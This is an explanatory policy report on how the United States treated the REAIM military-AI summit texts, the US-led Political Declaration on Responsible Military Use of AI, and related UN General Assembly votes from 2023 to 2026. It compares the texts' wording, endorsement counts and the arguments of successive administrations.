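# The United States, the REAIM Summits and the Political Declaration on Military AI

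## What the United States endorsed at The Hague and Seoul

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea started it in 2023. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a document that states can endorse to declare political support without taking on any legal duty. Under President Biden, the United States endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague in February 2023 and the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in September 2024. Under President Trump, it did not endorse the Pathways to Action from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

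The summits cover all military uses of AI. Weapons are the best known, but the uses also include software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence or plans supplies. Carnegie Council (2024), an ethics institute in New York, noted that the Blueprint applies to all of these. According to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the two founding governments chose this broad scope to widen a debate that had until then centred on lethal autonomous weapons.

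### How a summit works and what an endorsement commits a state to

The first summit, at The Hague, combined public and closed sessions, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. About 25 panels over two days were open to the public, and companies, universities and campaign groups took part alongside officials. On the second day, 80 states, many represented by ministers, met behind closed doors. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) puts attendance at about 2,000 delegates. The summit also produced a Global Commission, an expert body meant to clarify what military AI is and how states might govern it. The Seoul summit kept the same format. Representatives of more than 90 states joined a ministerial roundtable, held alongside three plenary discussions and 47 smaller sessions, according to South Korea's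 Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

Neither the Call nor the Blueprint contains a deadline, a reporting duty, an inspection or a penalty. Only three of the Blueprint's 20 points begin with "commit", and they commit endorsers to further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. Most of the others begin with words like "recognize" and "stress". The firmest line in the Call is a promise to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions.

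Just Security argued that the Call mattered politically because it united a sizeable group of states, committed them to keeping the subject on the international agenda and encouraged them to write national rules. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), treat endorsement as an indicator of how far a state supports limits on military AI. A year earlier, RSIS had argued more sceptically that the Blueprint would not advance governance unless states put resources behind its recommendations. These views are compatible, because an endorsement publicly signals where a government stands but, judging by the wording alone, restrains that government very little.

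The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is easy to confuse with REAIM because Washington launched it at the Hague summit. It is a separate, US-led text for states only, and its endorsers rose from 47 in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The US State Department (2024) added to the confusion by describing the Seoul summit as furthering discussions on the Declaration. In February 2023, neither the Declaration nor the summit's Call to Action referred to the other.

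The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons are older and narrower. A Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey from the American Society of International Law, reports that a clear majority of states in the talks wanted a binding instrument and that the United States opposed one. The dispute is still open. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 20 November 2026, the convention's latest review conference had ended without settling the next negotiating mandate. REAIM avoids that deadlock by not taking up the treaty question and by letting each state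 decide whether to join a text.

### The Call to Action

The Call, which REAIM (2023) issued at the end of the Hague summit, has 25 points. The first 16 are mostly shared observations, and the last nine are invitations to act.

Endorsers accept that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do across the military domain. They reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, while bearing in mind that people have limited time and capacity to supervise machines. They recognise that personnel who use AI should understand its limits, including bias in the data behind it. In point 8, they also acknowledge that a state that adopts AI too slowly may face a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough research, testing and assurance may cause inadvertent harm.

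The invitations are mild. They encourage states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI, train people, and exchange good practices. They encourage companies to share their good practices too, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and researchers to study the effects of rapid adoption, especially how humans and machines work together.

Almost none of this was new to the United States. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in January 2023, weeks before the summit, it had revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. NATO had agreed similar principles in 2021. Just Security described the summit as bringing "responsible AI", an idea Washington and NATO already used, to more states. Because the United States already had a national framework, it gave up little by inviting other states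 to write their own.

Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, set out the American position in the ministerial session. She said the United States approached military AI from the perspective of "responsible speed", meaning that efforts to gain the benefits of AI had to go together with safe and responsible behaviour, consistent with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. This is close to point 8 of the Call, which supports adoption on the condition that it is done with care. C4ISRNET's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* reported that Jenkins also spoke of an obligation to create "strong norms of responsible behavior", but that remark was about the US Declaration, which she was launching. The Dutch hosts welcomed the Declaration rather than treating it as a rival. In the closing address,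 *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) thanked the United States for having already responded to the Call with its own initiative on norms.

According to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, human rights experts and academics objected that the Call was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones, weapons that could kill with no human intervention, or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The preamble does list unintended escalation among worldwide concerns, but none of the 25 points proposes anything to prevent it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further at the summit and questioned whether "responsible AI" could prevent harmful military uses at all. Hoekstra's partial answer was that the effort differed from traditional arms control and was much more about managing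 risk. That describes the Call accurately but would not satisfy anyone who wants a prohibition.

### The Blueprint for Action

The Seoul document has fewer points than the 2023 Hague text but more content. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) groups its 20 points under three headings: the impact of AI on peace and security, the implementation of responsible AI, and future governance. Joyce Lee of Reuters reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives called it more action-oriented than the 2023 text.

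The Blueprint differs most clearly from the Call in the subjects it adds. It lists uses that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations and electronic warfare. It stresses that AI must not help spread weapons of mass destruction. It also calls it crucial to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, which the Call does not mention. The Blueprint refers to the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, while the Call does not name the bodies of law that apply.

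The wording on accountability became stronger between the two summits. In 2023 endorsers said they would work to keep humans responsible, and in the 2024 Blueprint they acknowledged that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They also acknowledged a need for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. This wording is nearer to the US Declaration, under which states maintain appropriate levels of human judgement, than to "meaningful human control", a stricter phrase that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later used to summarise the Blueprint but that does not appear in it.

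In Point 10 of the Blueprint, endorsers commit to "engaging in further discussions" and promoting dialogue on developing safeguards, but not to adopting them. These measures include rigorous testing and evaluation, verification and validation (checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose), national oversight, continuous monitoring, training, exercises and cyber security. In Point 11, endorsers likewise only encourage legal reviews and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as exchanging information so that rivals are less likely to misread each other.

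The Blueprint is weaker than the Call on data governance. States affirmed in the Call that data protection and data quality mechanisms should be in place from the early design phase of a system, but in the Blueprint they only acknowledged a need for further discussions on the subject.

A state that wanted to move fast could easily endorse all this, because Point 12 stresses that work on responsible AI can run in parallel with research, development and experimentation without hampering them. This is the same idea as "responsible speed." The United States also benefited from Point 19, which names the Political Declaration, alongside the UN weapons talks, among the initiatives that should complement one another. Dozens of governments thus acknowledged the American text in a document that the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored.

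Jenkins led the US delegation again. Announcing the trip, the US State Department said she would discuss the opportunities, challenges and risks of military AI with South Korea and other partners. It also noted that more than 50 nations had endorsed the Declaration.

### Who endorsed each text

At The Hague, the endorsers included the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, all the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia. The organisers did not invite Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend. Austria, Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse. Some of these governments favoured a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and according to Just Security, it was unclear whether such states saw "responsible AI" as a help or a threat to that goal.

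The endorsers at Seoul included the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and, this time, Ukraine. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial dialogue but chose not to endorse, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China had endorsed the Call in 2023, but had already recommended working through the UN.

A Reuters story of February 2026, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), says that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", endorsed a modest blueprint at the two earlier summits. That is correct for Seoul, but China did endorse the Call at The Hague. Reuters itself reported the endorsement in February 2023, and Lee repeated it in September 2024. The legal survey of October 2023 and RSIS in February 2026 agree. The error probably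 came from summarizing two documents in one sentence.

The totals for The Hague also vary. On 16 February 2023, Hoekstra spoke of more than 60 countries. A month later, Just Security counted 57, and so did *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* that October. Later reports round the number. Reuters put it at "around 60" in September 2024, and an RSIS commentary put it at more than 50 in February 2026.

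Such counts can differ partly because the lists stay open after a summit. The last point of the Call invites everyone else to join. The A Coruña count rose from 35 states on 5 February 2026 to 40 by 26 February, and to 45 by July on the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). But late joiners can't explain the difference at The Hague, because they can only raise a total and the larger figure came first. Hoekstra may have been estimating. Courthouse News reported that twenty of the nations attending had not endorsed that day, which would leave about 60 of the 80 at the roundtable. The exact count of 57 is the safer one for 2023.

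On 12 September 2024, two days after the Seoul summit closed, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that 61 countries had endorsed the summit's blueprint. Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* put attendance at 96 nations, so roughly a third of the governments present did not endorse it, even though the United States did.

The table sets these two choices beside the three that followed, including the votes on two UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI.

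| Date | Text | Administration | US choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Call to Action, The Hague | Biden | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Biden | Endorsed |
| 2024 | UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 | Biden | Voted for |
| 2025 | UN General Assembly Resolution 80/58 | Trump | Voted against |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Trump | Did not endorse |

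## The Political Declaration and the case for voluntary rules led by Washington

The REAIM documents mostly invite states to write their own rules for military AI. The Political Declaration is a short set of such rules, and most of it comes from the Pentagon. It draws on the department's five AI principles (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability) and on the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 has since ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again. The first draft of the Declaration came out in February 2023. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) described it as essentially existing US policy restated as proposed international norms.

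### The ten measures and the six commitments

The United States released a revised text in November 2023, after negotiating the wording with other governments. Its ten measures, lettered A to J, each set out what states "should" do.

Three of the Declaration's ten principles are about institutions. Armed forces should adopt and implement the principles (A). States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law, and should consider how AI could help protect civilians (B). Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems (C). Two principles are about people. Personnel should exercise appropriate care (E), and those who use or approve a system should be trained well enough to understand its limits (G). The other five are about the technology. Developers should minimise unintended bias (D), use methods and data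 that defence staff can audit (F), give each system a well-defined use (H), test it throughout its life (I) and build in safeguards against failure (J).

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) examines the Declaration measure by measure. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped develop it. Chris Jenks was a law-of-war adviser to the US Army. They wrote to promote the Declaration, so their reading is favorable, but it is the best guide to how small word choices affect the meaning of the text.

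Six of the Declaration's ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks read the word as a sliding scale: the worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the testing and the stronger the safeguards should be. That makes sense for a text that covers payroll software as well as weapons. But the Declaration does not set out such a scale, so each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

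The Declaration refers to "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate. An army short of air defence officers, for example, might build promotion software that favours them. States need only "minimize" unintended bias, since nobody can eliminate it. In measure E, the phrase "relevant personnel" limits the duty of care to people who work on a given system. A similar phrase in measure F has a larger effect. Methods and data should be open to a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that this does not include outsiders.

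The six commitments are firmer in grammar, because endorsing states "will" do these things. They will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation;
- support other appropriate efforts to ensure lawful and responsible use;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote the measures, and refine or add to them;
- engage the rest of the world, without prejudice to talks in other forums.

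The Declaration bans no weapon and no use of AI, and it creates no new legal obligations. It has no inspections, no deadline for reporting, no body that judges compliance and no penalty. States promise to release information, which is the closest the Declaration comes to verification, but each state chooses what to release.

### How the measures would apply to a targeting aid

According to Breaking Defense, the Declaration covers intelligence tools that help designate targets, such as the American Project Maven. One example would be software that scans drone video and flags likely enemy vehicles, leaving an officer to decide whether to strike.

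The army would start by defining the use (H), such as spotting armoured vehicles in open country. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official there, said he did not want governments to buy an AI application and then use it for something its designers never intended, because of the risk of mistakes and misinterpretation. Software built for open country, for example, might do badly in a town full of delivery trucks.

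Lawyers would then check whether forces could use the tool in line with international humanitarian law (B), including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Besides legal review, Steene and Jenks mention law-of-war training and channels for reporting violations as examples of an "appropriate step".

Because the tool could contribute to killing people, senior officials should oversee it (C). The American model for this is Directive 3000.09. In DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the directive's revision, said that several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. A tool that only advises an officer would probably not need these reviews, since they are for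 autonomous weapon systems. Measure C is broader than the directive in this respect, but it doesn't specify the form of oversight. It also extends only to deployment, and measures B, E and G govern the tool's use in the field.

Testing (I) would cover the defined use. If the software kept learning from new footage, the army would also have to monitor whether its safety features still worked. Engineers would look for bias in the data (D). CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by a University of Maryland research centre, notes that biased data could lead a system to misidentify noncombatants, with deadly results. Officers would learn to resist automation bias (G), the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation without thinking. If the tool began to flag ambulances, operators should be able to respond, for example by switching it off (J).

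An army that did all this would have a safer tool, but it would not have to tell any other government what the tests found or whether its lawyers had objected. None of the ten measures requires an officer to approve each strike. The preamble sets the looser condition that military AI be used within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

### What changed between February and November 2023

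Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced the twelve practices in the February version. Ten correspond one to one with measures A to J. The negotiators moved one of the other two, a promise of continued discussions, into the commitments and deleted the other, which concerned nuclear weapons. They also reworded much of what they kept.

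| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing |
| Human judgement | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Lawful use | "Effective steps" so that AI "will only be used" lawfully | "Appropriate steps" so that AI "will be used" lawfully; consider using AI to protect civilians |
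| Senior oversight | Of "all" high-consequence capabilities | "All" removed; oversight should be effective and appropriate |
| National principles | Adopt, publish and implement | Adopt and implement |
| Audit | Auditable, with no auditor specified | Transparent to and auditable by the state's own defence staff |
| Training | Understand capabilities and limits | The same, plus resist automation bias |
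| Switching off | An ability that states should design into systems | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Nothing |

The nuclear deletion is the most important change. Depp attributes it to governments that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. Palayer and Bruun (2025) give the same reason in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and say that Washington made the revisions to win broader support. US policy on this stayed the same. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained a similar commitment, and the United States had made a joint one with Britain and France. In May 2024 Dean repeated that only a human would decide on nuclear use, and said Washington would welcome similar statements from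 China and Russia. The idea returned that September in the Seoul Blueprint, which more than 60 countries endorsed, so not all non-nuclear states can have shared the objection.

By the time of the Seoul summit, the Declaration's measures no longer included "appropriate levels of human judgment", a favourite American phrase. This change has attracted less comment.

Depp considered the remaining changes minor or improvements, and pointed to the new mention of automation bias and the stronger wording on transparency. His assessment is fair for training. The change on audits is only partly an improvement, because the November text adds transparency but limits it to a state's own defence staff. The November wording on switching systems off is weaker. The promise to keep talking survives among the six commitments, although Depp wrote that it had been dropped, and only the reference to exports disappeared.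 Depp also noted a change from "deliberate" to "proactive" steps against bias. According to Steene and Jenks, "deliberate" appears in the Pentagon's principles and "proactive" in NATO's, which may explain the change.

### The Biden administration's argument and the case for a treaty

US officials started from the view that existing law was enough. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, they wanted to state how international humanitarian law applied to the new technology, without adding prohibitions. In May 2023 the United States and six other states proposed draft articles on prohibited weapons, distinction, proportionality, precautions and accountability. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the sponsors drew them from conclusions that the expert group had already endorsed, but the group did not adopt the draft. If the law is adequate,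 armed forces need help complying with it, and most of the declaration's ten measures are practical steps toward compliance.

The administration also argued that shared practice would prevent accidents. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, warned in 2023 about systems that were poorly designed, insufficiently tested or used by people who did not understand their limits. Dean called the measures "meta rules" because they apply to any AI application, whatever the technology. Voluntary rules look most promising for preventing accidents, because a military harms itself when its software fails and so has a reason to test properly even if nobody checks. This reasoning applies much less to a government that gains from careless or unlawful use.

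Finally, officials thought that militaries would accept rules that let them use AI. A US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote presents the Declaration as preserving the right to self-defence and the ability to develop and use military AI. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the technology would help countries meet their obligations under humanitarian law. Depp added that without agreed standards, some allies might refuse to integrate their forces with autonomous systems they consider unsafe. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, said the Declaration could offer a practical path towards binding international agreement.

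Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons saw the Declaration as an obstacle. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called the February text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on such a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder in tone but more precise in its criticism. Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the association, said any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and then violate them "with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos traced the US initiative to the dispute over a binding ban in the UN talks.

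The State Department official answered the charge of undermining a treaty by saying that the process was not an attempt to bypass the UN talks, and that disagreements there would continue but should not stop states from making progress elsewhere. The record since then mostly supports this. Austria endorsed the Declaration and took a leading role in its follow-up work, while also hosting a conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024 and sponsoring General Assembly resolutions on them. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the SIPRI chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026). Their statement left open whether the instrument should be legally binding. Eighteen of the 42 were among the 45 governments that had joined the United States in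 endorsing the Declaration in November 2023, so endorsing it had clearly not put them off negotiating.

Klare's point about enforcement has no such answer. A defender of the Declaration can say at most that a treaty was not available in 2023, because the UN group works by consensus and still had no agreed definition of the weapons after a decade of discussion. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might also not cover the targeting aid described above, because a human makes the final decision.

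### Who endorsed the Declaration

For more than eight months, no other government publicly joined. The number of participating governments then grew quickly. Reported totals differ by one or two, partly because some sources do not say whether they include the United States.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states in London on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks count 32 states in this group, while CNAS counts the United States and 30 others, and Depp also counts 31. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 46 states, including the United States. Nine days later, Vergun's Pentagon news story *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) gave the total as 47, so another state may have joined in between.

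| Date | Endorsers | United States included? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | None announced | Not applicable | *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* |
| 1 November 2023 | 31 or 32 | Yes for 31; not stated for 32 | CNAS; Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | Yes | U.S. State Department |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | Not stated | Vergun |
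| 9 January 2024 | 51 | Yes | DefenseScoop |
| 20 March 2024 | 54 | Not stated, but probably | CISSM |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | Not stated | Palayer and Bruun |

The March 2024 figure probably includes the United States. Just before that month's meeting, Breaking Defense reported that the total had risen to 53 from 46 in November, and the November total included the United States. In May, Dean spoke once of "we and now 54 partners", which would make 55 counting the United States, but elsewhere in the same briefing he called the endorsers a group of 54 countries.

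By Depp's account, more than half of the endorsers in March 2024 were European, though Singapore, Malawi, Libya and the Dominican Republic had also joined. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel had not, so only three of the world's nine nuclear-armed states had endorsed the Declaration. Depp supported it but said that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior". He wanted Washington to concentrate on undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, and on military partners such as Norway and the Philippines.

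### Follow-up work and the Declaration's standing since January 2025

The endorsers held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. CISSM, the co-host, counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some attending online. GovConExec reported that 46 of the countries were endorsers and 14 were observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting the principles into practice, and Pentagon staff presented a public toolkit for checking AI projects against responsible-AI practices.

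The meeting set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which dealt with defined uses, testing, safeguards and human override. The accountability group covered training and auditable documentation, and the oversight group covered legal reviews, the role of senior officials and unintended bias. Austria, Canada and Portugal chaired these other two groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Endorsers also presented their work at a UN side event that October. US officials wanted a different country to host the plenary each year, and planned the next one for 2025.

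It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Bruun and colleagues, in their review of military AI diplomacy in 2025, record no meeting of endorsers and mention the Declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in a report by the UN secretary-general. A meeting could have gone unnoticed, since the 2024 plenary was held behind closed doors. But in February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, wrote of capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that REAIM could absorb some of it. Horowitz had helped to run US policy in this area, so his use of the past tense is some evidence that the work had stopped.

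The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the US endorsement, but it has reorganised the bureau that handled the Declaration, Dean's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability. In July 2025 the State Department merged it with the nonproliferation bureau and assigned AI-related threats to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno described these changes to the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026). He did not mention the Declaration when he described the work of the two new bureaus. He said the Bureau of Emerging Threats' work included promoting "American AI security as the international gold standard" and penalising adversaries that misuse AI.

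American diplomats had used similar language at the UN a few months earlier, in October. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) said the country continued to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". It cited President Trump's AI Action Plan but did not name the Declaration.

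## The second Trump administration's case for staying out

In autumn 2025 the United States opposed a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting its predecessor a year earlier. American diplomats cited national sovereignty and the quality of American rules. Those arguments apply less clearly to the REAIM text that the United States declined to endorse the following February, because REAIM is not a UN process.

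### The votes on resolutions 79/239 and 80/58

The two UN resolutions are both titled "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security". In resolution 79/239, of 2024, the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report on them. In resolution 80/58, of 2025, it decided to convene informal exchanges in Geneva about that report. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the topics include opportunities and challenges, as well as "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps". Resolution 80/58 gives nobody a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it moves governments from submitting written views to discussing possible norms in person.

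The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

The United States also opposed two related texts in the same session. One, on lethal autonomous weapons, called for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" and passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The other demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI, pending the elimination of nuclear weapons, and passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France also voted against the nuclear text, but both had earlier joined the United States in a commitment to human control over nuclear use, so a vote against the text is poor evidence that a government wants machines to make nuclear decisions. Neither country opposed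 resolution 80/58 or abstained on it, so the United States differed from two close allies on the general question of military AI.

### The American argument at the UN

The United States argued in its *Explanation of vote* that the resolution risked starting down a path towards a global governance regime with "centralized control" over AI and over American forces. It gave this explanation in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does.

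General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the informal exchanges this one called for bind nobody. The administration's best defense is that it was objecting to where the process might lead. In 2024 governments had asked for a report, and a year later they asked for meetings whose agenda included norms and next steps. A government that dislikes where such a process is likely to lead has some reason to refuse early. The talks on autonomous weapons support this a little, since most of the Assembly now wants them to lead to negotiations. But years of meetings in the expert group have not produced a treaty, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so the United States would have had many later chances to refuse.

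The diplomats also called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because a state gives up no legal authority by attending a discussion. In the same statement, the United States joined the consensus on a resolution on the UN's cybersecurity working group, so it does not treat every UN process on a sensitive technology as a threat to sovereignty.

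The argument would be more persuasive if it were about political pressure. Once most governments have agreed on a norm, allies may hesitate to work with a military that ignores it, and domestic critics can cite it. That pressure is real, but Washington meant the Political Declaration to put the same kind of pressure on other countries, so an objection to all norms would also count against the Declaration. The argument works better as an objection to norms that the United States does not lead.

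The administration claimed that UN work would "stifle innovation" but did not explain how. Perhaps the strongest argument for this claim is that armed forces increasingly buy commercial AI, so strict military rules could also affect civilian developers. That worry would be reasonable if Resolution 80/58 created a binding regime with powers over research, but it does not. In Seoul, the United States had also endorsed the view that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development.

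The third argument was that the United States already sets the "gold standard" for using AI, in military affairs as elsewhere. As evidence, the diplomats said the Pentagon was the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapon systems and to adopt ethical principles for AI. Those are real achievements, but being first is little evidence that the rules are good enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 revision of the weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, kept shortcomings of the 2012 original. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was more favourable to the 2012 version and called its senior review process "incredibly rigorous". It also noted that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that it exempted some systems, such as cyber weapons,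 from the review.

Even if the American rules are the best available, they do not govern anyone else's weapons. A supporter of the administration could answer that talks among nearly 200 governments might produce something worse, either too vague to help or too strict to accept. That is a fair reason to vote against a bad text later, but a weaker reason to oppose a meeting where American officials could have argued for their own standard.

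The diplomats also said they would welcome "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". REAIM, which had a summit due within months, was an obvious place for it.

### What the United States declined at A Coruña

The Pathways to Action, which REAIM (2026) issued at the Spanish summit, has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven are introductory. In the other 21, endorsers invite states, companies, universities and other groups to act. Press reports cited 20 principles, perhaps because they left out the last paragraph, which is a request to future summit hosts.

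The document is more practical than its two predecessors. It calls for AI that is "responsible by design", meaning that developers apply the principles from the earliest planning until the system is retired. It says armed forces should assess a system's legal, humanitarian and operational risks before using it in operations, and give personnel time to become familiar with it. They should also write testing requirements into procurement, limit each system to the uses they have tested it for, keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons in line with their existing obligations. The document also encourages governments to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

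The Pathways proposes voluntary confidence-building measures among states, including sharing information on national policies and methods of legal review, joint table-top exercises, visits to centres of excellence and crisis-communication arrangements. It attaches the condition "consistent with national security" to the information-sharing and the visits.

The 2026 document's wording on human control is moderate. Decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should depend on the context, the function and the technology. This is close to the "appropriate" levels of judgement in American policy. The document omits the Seoul document's commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, so that commitment can't have been an obstacle in 2026. A new passage warns that AI may advance faster than methods for assuring its safety, and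 mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as possibilities.

Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 endorsers, and the United States is not among them. Its explanation of vote at the UN does not mention REAIM, so any account of the refusal based on that statement is an inference.

One possible explanation is that the text was too closely tied to the UN. In its third paragraph, endorsers "note" both General Assembly resolutions, including the one that the United States had just opposed. They also describe REAIM as a place to develop ideas that "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". Spain may have wanted to go further. According to *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit*, Particle News' digest of other outlets' reporting, the Spanish official Alberto Ucelay urged a standing dialogue with the UN, and Spain moved to bring the pledge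 into UN forums. An administration that had promised to reject UN efforts to control AI could have seen the Pathways as an indirect way of advancing them.

This only partly explains the refusal. To "note" a resolution is not to support it, and the United States had endorsed the Seoul document, which also referred to UN talks. It might also have accepted the text in Spain while rejecting parts of it, as it had done on cyber security. There it joined the consensus but dissociated itself from five passages of the working group's final report because of references to subjects such as gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

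The 2024 Seoul Blueprint mentioned the Political Declaration, but the Pathways does not. A government that prefers norms it leads therefore had less to gain from endorsing the Pathways than the Blueprint. There is no direct evidence that this omission influenced the decision to stay out.

The administration may also have wanted to avoid anything that might slow adoption. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force in January 2026, weeks before the summit. Risk assessments, familiarisation periods and audit trails take time. But the Pathways only invites states to adopt them, and American policy already required much of the same work. Endorsing it would have added little practical burden, which suggests that the administration objected more to the forum, or to joint commitments in general, than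 to the practices themselves.

### NSPM-11 and the rules at home

President Trump set out his own policy four months later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum shows which practices in the international texts the administration wants for its own forces, though it came too late to have caused the refusal at A Coruña.

The memorandum replaced NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, along with its associated guidance. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. He ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced commercial models widely available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption.

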